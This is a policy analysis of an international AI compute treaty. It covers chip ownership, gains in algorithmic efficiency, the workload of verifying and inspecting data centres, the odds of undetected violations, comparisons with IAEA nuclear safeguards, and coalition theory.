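### Whether ownership is becoming more concentrated

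The five largest owners increased their share from 63% to 71% in less than two years, but the amount of compute owned by others also grew. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so it began the year at just under 7 million H100-equivalents. Other owners had at most about 2.5 million of these, assuming their share was no higher than the 37% they held in early 2024. By the end of the year they had 5.8 million, and the number of 10^26 runs their chips could support at once had risen from about 85 to 200.

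The five companies' share may not rise much further. Epoch AI's newsletter announced the share along with its writer's hunch that it would prove to be a peak. Epoch AI also reports that customers other than these five led Nvidia's growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Anthropic has ordered TPUs of its own, with about 600,000 due in 2026. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what xAI owned at the end of 2025.

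In April 2025, Dean forecast that between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027, the share held by smaller American owners would fall from 18% to 9%, and the share held outside the United States and China would fall from 9% to 5%. His forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's later estimate. His forecasts for individual companies were much less accurate. He expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, but it ended the year with about 550,000 in total.

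Use may become more concentrated even if ownership does not. OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year, while the world's stock has tripled each year. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and both grew at OpenAI's pace, their share would double in two and a half years. Everyone else's compute would still grow more than elevenfold in that time. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

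The record of sites does not clearly show whether compute is becoming more concentrated or more dispersed. Epoch AI found that the largest site's compute has doubled every seven months, only slightly faster than the world's stock grew in 2025, so the largest site's share has stayed roughly constant. The number of listed sites rose from 75 in August 2026 to 99 in late November, but this is weak evidence of dispersion because Epoch AI was still widening its search. Since September the count has risen by 13, while estimated coverage of the world's stock has only gone from 44% to 45%. This suggests that the stock grew about as fast as the listed capacity, though the uncertainty in coverage is far larger than the change.

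A change in export policy could shift national shares faster than new factories could. The United States has approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100, though Nvidia had not shipped any by January 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The purchase would also more than double China's end-of-2025 stock of roughly two million H100-equivalents.

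Elsewhere, governments are promoting data centres on their own territory under the label "sovereign AI". These projects accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, which would correspond to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents on the assumptions above. Epoch AI finds that companies own most of the projects, even where a government sponsors them. More are coming, including Stargate UAE, a large campus in Abu Dhabi.

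Sovereign AI projects add governments whose consent inspectors would need, but they do not make those governments independent suppliers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American security think tank CNAS, says it is hard to imagine any such project outside China that uses no American technology. In June 2026, it counted 21 projects to train models below the frontier from scratch. A host government could refuse to let inspectors into a data centre, but it would struggle to expand or replace the hardware inside if the United States cut off the supply of new chips.

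## How efficiency gains enlarge the group of capable actors

A government that can't buy new chips can still train better models on the ones it has, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of computation. New chips also do more work per dollar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two trends into *compute efficiency*, the performance a developer gets for a given amount of spending on training. In the paper's example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

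### Access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as

performance = f_a(f_h(spending)),

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Hardware makers improve f_h and AI researchers improve f_a. As a result, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. Every existing budget also buys more performance than before, which they call the *performance effect*. It lets the largest investors reach new capabilities before anyone else.

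They illustrate both effects with a "Capability X" that nobody can afford at first, but that a large investor, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual can reach. They give no budgets or dates, so the table below uses invented ones. It assumes that X initially costs $300 million and that hardware gets 1.3 times cheaper each year, the rate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The last two columns assume that better algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of three or six each year.

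| Actor | Training budget | Years until X, threefold | Years until X, sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $100 million | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Company | $1 million | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Individual | $10,000 | 7.6 | 5.0 |

The wait between two actors is the logarithm of the ratio of their budgets divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain. A hundredfold difference in budget therefore means a wait of 3.4 years at the slower rate and 2.2 years at the faster one. Faster progress shortens the time in which only the large investor has X, but when the company reaches X, the large investor can still buy 100 times as much compute and may already have capabilities well beyond X.

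This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of improvements at once and that actors use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Leading developers widen their lead by raising their spending faster than others and keeping some discoveries secret, while published or stolen models narrow it. The lead also shrinks when better performance stops being useful, which Pilz and colleagues call a *performance ceiling*. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can now barely improve their accuracy.

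### The chips needed to match GPT-4

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which about 6,100 H100s could perform in 100 days under the earlier assumptions. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to match GPT-4 in later years, at three rates of improvement in algorithms and data.

| Years after GPT-4 | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
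| 0 | 6,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 610 |
| 2 | 680 | 170 | 61 |
| 3 | 230 | 28 | 6 |
| 4 | 76 | 5 | under 1 |

At $1.80 per chip-hour, the chip time for the original run would cost about $26 million. Four years later it would cost about $330,000 at the threefold rate and $20,000 at the sixfold rate. Many universities could afford $330,000, and many individuals could afford $20,000.

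The rate also determines when such a run could escape inspection. Scher and colleagues would leave 16-chip clusters unmonitored. If efficiency gains are counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, one of these clusters could match GPT-4 in a 100-day run by mid-2026 at the sixfold rate, but not until August 2028 at the threefold rate.

These figures describe what the best available methods would allow, but developers may not use those methods. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. Meta used about 1.8 times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4, so it caught up through more compute rather than more efficient training.

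### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covered only the pre-training of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the long first round in which a model learns from general text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's result as the compute needed halving every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year.

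The sixfold rate is more recent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

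The weak point is k, because the yearly gain depends heavily on which models are used to estimate it. It is fourfold with the Llama 2 family alone and twentyfold with Llama 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues also left out models trained by distillation, so their figure reflects how efficiently the leaders train and may understate how quickly followers can copy them.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the minimum compute used to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each level of a capability index, the analysis fits a line through the models that set a new low for compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls almost 60-fold. This *catch-up* rate is closer to what a treaty has to contend with, because followers know that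 the capability is achievable and can train on the leader's output.

The method is fragile because individual trend lines fall by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year, and some rest on only two or three models. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Dropping both lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic's other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have trained newer models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the critic predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, so the two sides disagreed less than their exchange suggests.

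Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay giving one researcher's view, reviews all these estimates and settles on tenfold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Uncertainty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training only |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | The most capable models, without distillation |
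| Epoch AI essay | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training, including later rounds |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Catch-up, including distillation |

Estimates that cover more sources of improvement have higher central figures, so the estimates conflict less than they seem to. But their ranges overlap almost completely. A planner could reasonably use threefold as a cautious figure for how fast the requirement falls and twentyfold as a pessimistic one, but should not rely on either.

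### Whether small developers benefit equally

All four estimates assume, perhaps wrongly, that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. The Epoch AI essay describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of language model at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress so far has mostly favoured large runs. If so, somebody with five chips would gain less than the GPT-4 table implies. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, ten thousand times less than the lowest limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

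*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the minimum compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. When small developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Some of the small models may have learned from larger ones, which would make their developers look more efficient than they were.

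A treaty could also change the direction of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have chosen methods that favour large runs because they expected to keep increasing compute. If a treaty stopped them from scaling up, they might look for methods that work well in small runs. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A limit on large runs might therefore slow the discoveries that would undermine it. Nobody has tested which effect would be stronger.

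### Capability that a count of large runs misses

Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer, adjusting for release date, to measure how closely training compute tracks capability. Models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th percentile to reach the same performance. Two models could therefore perform equally well even if one was far above a treaty's compute limit and the other far below it.

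GPT-5 is a prominent example because it appears to have outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 on their scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. The Epoch AI essay puts GPT-5's training compute at about 10^26 FLOP, or about a fifth of Grok 4's, while Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 3.8 × 10^26. OpenAI has not confirmed either compute estimate.

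Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, a later round of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Developers use it to produce reasoning models. According to the Epoch AI essay, the first of these did about as well on science and mathematics tests as earlier methods would have with ten times the compute.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that reasoning models, by using extra compute to answer, weaken rules based on the size of the pre-training run and could allow many more companies to produce leading models. But Barnett points out that a model that becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of compute to answer may need a large cluster that inspectors already watch.

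Distillation lets a developer skip much of the work of training a model. DistilBERT, an early example that the Epoch AI essay cites, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. A count would list DistilBERT at only that 3%, because the compute used to train the original is counted separately. But someone has to train the stronger model first, so distillation spreads existing capabilities much more readily than it creates new ones.

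The quickest way to get a capable model is to download a finished one. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or adapt them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months; its earlier estimate was three. The lag is longer for some skills, including cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The leading open model for those capabilities was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the true average is nearer eight months.

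Even a lag of eight months is much shorter than the two to three years that a hundredfold difference in budget would cause, and shorter than the lag used to be. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, 23 months passed between when OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and when Meta released an equally good open model, OPT-175B. The cost of the final training run fell from about $12 million to $1.7 million over that time.

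The same study shows why users and developers need separate counts. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that only companies with more than $10 million, sometimes working with universities or governments, had built a model like GPT-3 by 2022, but hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and resources to run one. Those users do not count as capable actors under a treaty on training, because they could not have produced the model. They would matter if the model were dangerous to use, or if they could make it dangerous with a little more training.

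### What a treaty has to control

These trends threaten a treaty if models become dangerous at some fixed level of capability, because more actors can reach that level every year. They may not threaten it if only the most advanced models are dangerous, because few developers can train those models, and that group may stay small.

The case for concentrating on the frontier starts with the performance effect, which means that the largest investors encounter each new danger first. A government that supervises them can learn of the danger before it spreads. By the time others catch up, the leaders have stronger models to defend with. Pilz and colleagues give the example of using an advanced model to find security flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Mertens and colleagues give evidence that the group at the frontier can stay small. They attribute 80–90% of frontier performance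 to training compute and conclude that developers without superior access to compute are likely to fall behind the frontier.

That evidence is getting old, though, because the data end in March 2025, with GPT-4.5 as the best model, before reasoning models had spread widely. According to the Epoch AI essay, capabilities have since improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

The case for a fixed level is that some harms do not depend on who is ahead. Someone might use a fairly capable biological model to design a toxic agent, and Pilz and colleagues warn that even a better model might not find a cure. A system that humans cannot control would be dangerous even if many better systems existed. Barnett extends the concern to models that could automate AI research, because they could help produce a more dangerous successor. He also argues that the spread of models is almost impossible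 to reverse. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and no one can prove to a rival government that every copy of a model is gone.

On this view, the chip counts in earlier sections will soon be out of date. A capability that takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days in 2026 would take about 3,200 in 2028 if the requirement falls threefold a year, and about 800 if it falls sixfold. Even at the slower rate, everyone who can train at about 10^25 FLOP today could reach that capability by 2028, joining the 10 to 20 organisations that can already train at 10^26.

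A ban would weaken the argument for watching only the frontier, because that argument depends on the leaders continuing to pull ahead. Like a performance ceiling, a ban would hold them in place while others caught up. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about a pause that developers agree among themselves. Such a pause can work while few actors have the dangerous capability, but the longer it lasts, the more actors gain that capability through the access effect. The frontier argument is therefore a stronger case for supervising the leading developers than for stopping them.

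Experience so far does not settle the dispute. Models as capable as GPT-4 are now free to download, and even Barnett would let people keep using existing models. So if there is a fixed danger level, it is probably above the level of the models that are already widely available. Barnett concedes that nobody can say where that level is, or predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

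Open-weight models reach the cyber capabilities of the best closed models after six or seven months. If evidence showed that defenders with early access to a new model regularly use that time to fix the flaws it can find, the spread of cyber capabilities would be tolerable and supervising the leaders might be enough. Otherwise, the case for the fixed-level view would be stronger. Biology would need a separate test, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update.

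Researchers could also measure how much followers depend on leaders by training small models with and without material from stronger ones. The catch-up estimates that include distillation are several times higher than the estimate that excludes it, but their methods differ too much to attribute the gap to distillation. If most catching up depends on stronger models, a ban on the largest runs would also slow the followers; otherwise, the number of capable actors would keep growing under the ban.

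## How more actors change the work of monitoring

Inspectors have more to do as the number of capable actors grows, but how much more depends on whether that growth adds new states, sites and chips as well as new firms.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that parties use their declared chips as they claim and within the rules. They also have to confirm that nobody is making large undeclared use of chips, at known or hidden data centres. In practice that takes five steps, and the amount of work at each step depends on a different count.

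| Step | What drives the work most | What else adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | States and chip owners | Developers, if they must report each run |
| Check the declarations | Sites | Chips, especially if the treaty's limit is low |
| Look for undeclared sites | States | Chips leaving the factories |
| Establish what declared chips are doing | Chips | Developers |
| Resolve suspicions | Sites | States, because one case can involve several |

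### How the work grows at each step

Every large owner of chips would first report how many it has and where they are, and every large user would report what it does with them. Each additional state adds work, because it needs an authority to collect the reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, relies on national authorities of this kind and trains their staff. In 2024 the IAEA began a new round of this support with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. More chips add little reporting work as long as the same few companies own most of them.

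More developers need not add much monitoring work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies confirm the notification before renting out the chips. A few cloud companies would then do much of the checking for a larger number of developers.

Inspectors would next visit the declared sites to count chips and look for tampering. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that they visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips or racks. The 29,000 H100-equivalents needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP are 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known site. If someone had tampered with the monitoring on 2% of the chips there, inspectors who examined 150 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding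 at least one of those chips. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times lower, they would be looking for only 290 chips and would need about 15,000 checks for the same confidence. Inspectors would also need to make another visit for each additional site, however small.

Governments also have to look for chips that nobody has declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, five of which need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite images, information from insiders, energy-use data, customs records and financial records. This work grows mainly with the number of states, because each has its own territory, power grid and customs service. Adding chips to one site hardly increases it, since a bigger site is easier to spot.

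*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. The work of monitoring then grows with the number of chips sold, but it gets easier if export controls keep the chips in a few countries, because fewer governments have to cooperate.

Knowing where chips are does not show what they are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs what its chips do and inspectors verify as much of the log as they can. The unverified chip-hours must be too few for a forbidden training run. One way to verify the log is to repeat a sample of the work in a second data centre that both sides trust.

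The margin for error in these accounts shrinks as owners add chips. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29% of the capacity of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but 2% of Colossus 2's. If the United States has 72% of the world's 30 million H100-equivalents, the run would take about 0.13% of the national total. A 1% error would be tolerable at either site, but across the country it would equal about seven such runs. If the stock triples every year, as it did in 2025, national accounts that are barely accurate enough to enforce a fixed limit will need to be three times as accurate a year later. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to monitor only activities that use hundreds of thousands of chips. This would allow for larger errors, but it could not enforce a low limit.

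More developers would also mean more inspection work. Inspectors would need confidential access to each developer's models, data and code, and each developer would want proof that nobody could steal them.

Inspectors will sometimes find something they cannot explain. Baker and colleagues propose that they first ask for clarification, then investigate, demand more intrusive checks, call for a temporary pause at the site or impose partial penalties. Some of this work would come from false alarms at sites where everyone is following the rules. If one visit in 50 produced a false alarm, visiting 100 sites twice a year would produce four false alarms a year, and visiting 3,000 sites twice a year would produce 120. Any of these could turn into a dispute with a government.

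One case can also involve several governments, as in the earlier example of a Chinese developer using an American company's chips in Malaysia. Baker and colleagues propose making cloud companies and host governments responsible for reporting violations. If one of them failed to report a violation it could reasonably have noticed, inspectors could treat that as a sign of complicity.

### What the studies say about feasibility

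The main studies agree that inspections of data centres could begin long before engineers finish the technology for monitoring chips remotely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, while most other methods need years of research. Engineers could probably design and test one of the faster options, a secure processor attached to existing chips, in under two years. MIRI's *Summary* of that report, published in March 2026, still lists better algorithms and training across many sites among the core difficulties.

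In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could after about five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They expect devices outside the chips, for example in networking equipment, to be the quickest technical route, possibly taking only several months to design, build and deploy. New features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. Their scheme also needs a neutral data centre that rival states build and secure together, so they can test sensitive models and data without either side seeing the other's.

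Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. The human layers need the least preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Until much more research is done, a determined state could probably get around the technical ones. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts to check their findings, but their paper had not been through formal peer review.

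Few cost estimates exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for monitoring built into hardware that range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility". Spending $50 million would come to less than $2 for each of the world's 30 million H100-equivalents, so the optimistic figure probably covers developing the hardware but not fitting it to every chip.

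The studies differ most in how many sites they expect to cover. The UN brief relies on the small number of companies involved, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would inspect only the largest clusters. Wasil and colleagues warn that satellites and similar methods have important limitations when compute is spread across smaller sites. Baker and colleagues would cover any collection of thousands of chips under one owner's control, even if it were spread across many places.

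Harack and colleagues deliberately assume, pessimistically, that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is nearly as cautious, warning that developers might split a large run across several groups of about 5,000 chips. MIRI adds that monitoring only the large data centres would give cheaters a reason to use small ones. Harack and colleagues' conclusion is more reassuring for a treaty with many actors, because it does not depend on the chips staying in a few places.

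Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could enforce a fixed compute limit indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve. They would instead use verification to monitor the most advanced models. Limits on making and buying chips could keep verification working for longer, but at a high cost.

### Training across distant sites

The number of sites inspectors have to visit depends partly on whether a large training run needs a large site. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. According to *Agora* (2026), chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers in a data centre can exchange tens of gigabytes. Connections between distant sites are much slower. Researchers have tried to reduce the traffic by having each site train separately and combining the results only occasionally.

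Distributed training works for small models. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch and a 9-billion-parameter model built from an existing one. Both performed as well as centrally trained models that used similar data and compute.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Its developers describe it as substantially larger than earlier runs on globally distributed hardware. They found its performance competitive with that of centrally trained models of similar size, including Llama 2 70B, though they caution that the models differed in their data and training methods. If Covenant-72B had trained on as much data as Llama 2 70B, 2 trillion tokens, the usual formula would give

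6 × 72 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is about one six-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. It is less than a hundredth of a 10^26 limit, but only 14% below the 10^24 limit in the strictest treaty draft. Inspectors enforcing the higher limit can concentrate on large sites for now, but those enforcing the lower one would already have to account for widely scattered training.

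Public experiments may understate what is possible, because a state or a large company could connect a few big data centres far better than volunteers can connect their own machines. But nobody has shown publicly that the volunteers' methods work at the frontier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of decentralised computing, finds that most of the promising results are for models with a few billion parameters, and finds no clear measurements of how costs change as models get larger and sites get further apart. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (October 2026) says that recent progress has come almost entirely from a few large companies with vast centralised facilities.

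If training across many sites became efficient, the number of sites to monitor would rise even if nobody bought another chip. By the earlier estimate, the chips outside Epoch AI's list of large data centres could fill at most about 570 sites of 29,000 H100-equivalents each. If sites with 5,000 also had to be monitored, the maximum would be about 3,300, nearly six times as many. This would make site visits harder, but it would affect tracking chips from the factory less, because the number of chips would stay the same.

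Training on scattered chips could also make it unclear who the actor is. Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run without permission, so no single organisation controlled all the chips. Baker and colleagues treat a scattered collection of chips as one cluster only if a single entity controls it. A treaty that used their definition would need another rule for who had to declare a run like this.

### The chance of an undetected violation

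Even if inspectors can cover every actor, more actors mean more chances for one of them to cheat successfully. Suppose that each actor has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year and that inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a cheater. Both figures are invented. The chance that a particular actor cheats and escapes is then 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, and the chance of at least one undetected violation among n actors is

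1 − 0.99^n.

The last column of the table shows how good detection would have to be to hold that chance at 5%.

| Actors | Chance of at least one undetected violation | Detection needed to hold it at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 80% |
| 12 | 11% | 91% |
| 50 | 39% | 98% |
| 200 | 87% | 99.5% |

To hold the risk at 5%, inspectors can miss no more than about one violation in five when there are five actors, and about one in 50 when there are 50. If each of the layers that Baker and colleagues describe catches 80% of violations, and the layers fail independently, two together catch 96% and three catch 99.2%. Five actors would therefore need one layer, and 50 would need three. If each layer took the same amount of work per actor, monitoring 50 actors would take 30 times as much work as monitoring five.

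Extra layers of monitoring help only if they cover every step. A cheater will choose the step where the risk of being caught is lowest, so Baker and colleagues judge a system by its weakest step. If inspectors caught 99% of violations at declared sites but only 60% at hidden ones, the calculation should use a figure close to 60%.

The formula also assumes that each actor's chance of cheating and escaping is independent of the others'. Detection might instead fail for everyone at once. Suppose that all inspectors rely on the same monitoring device and that there is a 20% chance that it has a flaw that lets every cheater escape. With 50 actors, the chance of at least one undetected violation is then

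0.20 × (1 − 0.95^50) ≈ 18%,

which is less than half of the 39% in the table. It can never exceed 20%, however many actors there are. But in the cases where the device does fail, an average of two or three actors cheat undetected in the same year.

Cheating may spread if actors come to suspect one another. If each actor's chance of cheating rises from 5% to 20%, the chance of an undetected violation among 50 actors rises from 39% to 87%, the same as for 200 actors in the table. Good detection discourages cheating because actors expect inspectors to catch them.

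The risk also depends on who the additional actors are. Suppose that 12 of the 50 fit the original assumptions, which puts the risk from those 12 alone at 11%. If the other 38 each have only a 0.5% chance of cheating, because they have few chips or little interest in a large run, the total risk rises to 15%. If the 38 are instead as likely to cheat as the rest, but inspectors catch only half of the cheaters among them because their sites are small, the total risk rises to 66%.

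Detection may get worse as the number of actors grows. If the staff watching 12 actors had to watch 50, and their chance of catching a cheater fell from 80% to 50%, the risk that at least one actor cheats undetected would rise from 11% to 72%. Whether that happens depends on whether governments pay for more inspectors.

### Nuclear inspections as a comparison

Nuclear inspectors already cover far more places than an AI treaty would have to at first. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 checks at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The agency applied its system of checks, called safeguards, in 190 states. It has 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors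 spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023 and covered about 1,300 locations. That is about 11 days a year per location and 40 days in the field per inspector.

At the same rates, about 27 inspectors could cover the 99 data centres on Epoch AI's list, and about 80 could cover 300 sites. Covering 3,300 sites would take about 900 inspectors, about two and a half times as many as the IAEA has. So the number of sites alone does not make monitoring impossible.

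But rival powers have accepted much less inspection of each other. Wasil and colleagues cite New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which provided for 18 inspections a year. Visiting each of the 99 data centres twice a year would require 198 inspections.

Periodic visits are also less informative for chips than for nuclear material. Inspectors can seal a container of uranium and check months later that nobody has opened it, but they cannot seal a working data centre. Counting its chips does not show what they computed between visits. Keeping one inspector at each of 300 sites every day would take 109,500 inspector-days a year, nearly eight times the IAEA's fieldwork. An AI inspectorate would therefore depend much more on cameras, logs and monitoring devices, including some that do not exist yet.

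AI computing is growing far faster than the nuclear industry. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone, while nuclear material under safeguards had grown 24% since 2010, or less than 3% a year, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Even with this slower growth, the IAEA is short of money. Massimo Aparo, the head of its safeguards department, says in World Nuclear News' 2026 *Viewpoint* that its finances are more strained than ever.

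The IAEA's legal powers are also weakest in China and the United States, the two countries where an AI treaty would need inspectors first. Both are among the five nuclear-armed states that accept safeguards voluntarily, and the IAEA's findings for these states cover only selected facilities.

Large numbers of inspections have not solved the problem of undeclared nuclear activity. The IAEA has its widest rights of access in 138 states, where World Nuclear News reports that inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes with two hours' notice. According to Sada El-Balad, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 of those states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 2025. For the other 63, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had undeclared material.

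Monitoring depends on access, which a single state can end. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that for almost a year it had been unable to enter the Iranian facilities attacked in June 2025. It had lost its unbroken record of the nuclear material there, which it calls continuity of knowledge. In November, Sky News Arabia's *وكالة الطاقة الذرية تدعو إيران للتعاون حول مخزونها النووي* reported that the IAEA still did not know exactly where Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it held any nuclear material. Under an AI treaty, a site with 29,000 H100-equivalents could complete three training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year without inspections.

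## How more actors change the chance of agreement

For a treaty to hold, each party must expect to do better inside it than outside it. Monitoring helps, because states are more willing to hold back when they can see others doing the same, but it cannot make a government sign or stay. Theories of cooperation generally predict that agreement gets harder as the number of parties grows. How well this prediction fits AI depends on whether the parties are firms or states, and on how much damage a single defector can do.

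### Why large groups struggle to cooperate

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives three reasons why states cooperate less easily in large groups. One is that bargaining takes more work. Two parties have one relationship to manage, five have ten and 20 have 190. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments could settle between them, with the crisis of 1914, when it was much harder to work out which governments mattered and what each wanted.

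A larger group of states is more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, misreads what others are doing or cannot control its own agencies. It is also harder to punish a cheater without harming other states. When only two states limit training and one cheats, the other can resume training and only the cheater suffers. In a group of 20, a state that resumes training in response to one cheater also harms the 18 others that complied, and they may then abandon the limit too.

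Weak punishment encourages free-riding, where each member would like the others to provide something that benefits everyone. This is the central problem in the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. A small group may gain enough to go ahead without the rest. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that the group cannot then punish the free riders by stopping, because it would harm itself.

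### How large a self-enforcing coalition can be

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce, so countries join and comply only if it suits them. He found in two models, one of them an infinitely repeated game, that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a country that restrains itself loses 4.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. No country would restrain itself alone. Five countries acting together would each gain 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. If one of them left, the other four would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. A coalition of five is therefore stable. A coalition of six is not, because a member would get 1.5 by staying but 5 by leaving, since the other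 five would continue.

The stable size is five however many countries there are. The share of the possible gain that the coalition achieves is

5 ÷ number of countries,

which is half with ten countries, a quarter with 20 and a tenth with 50.

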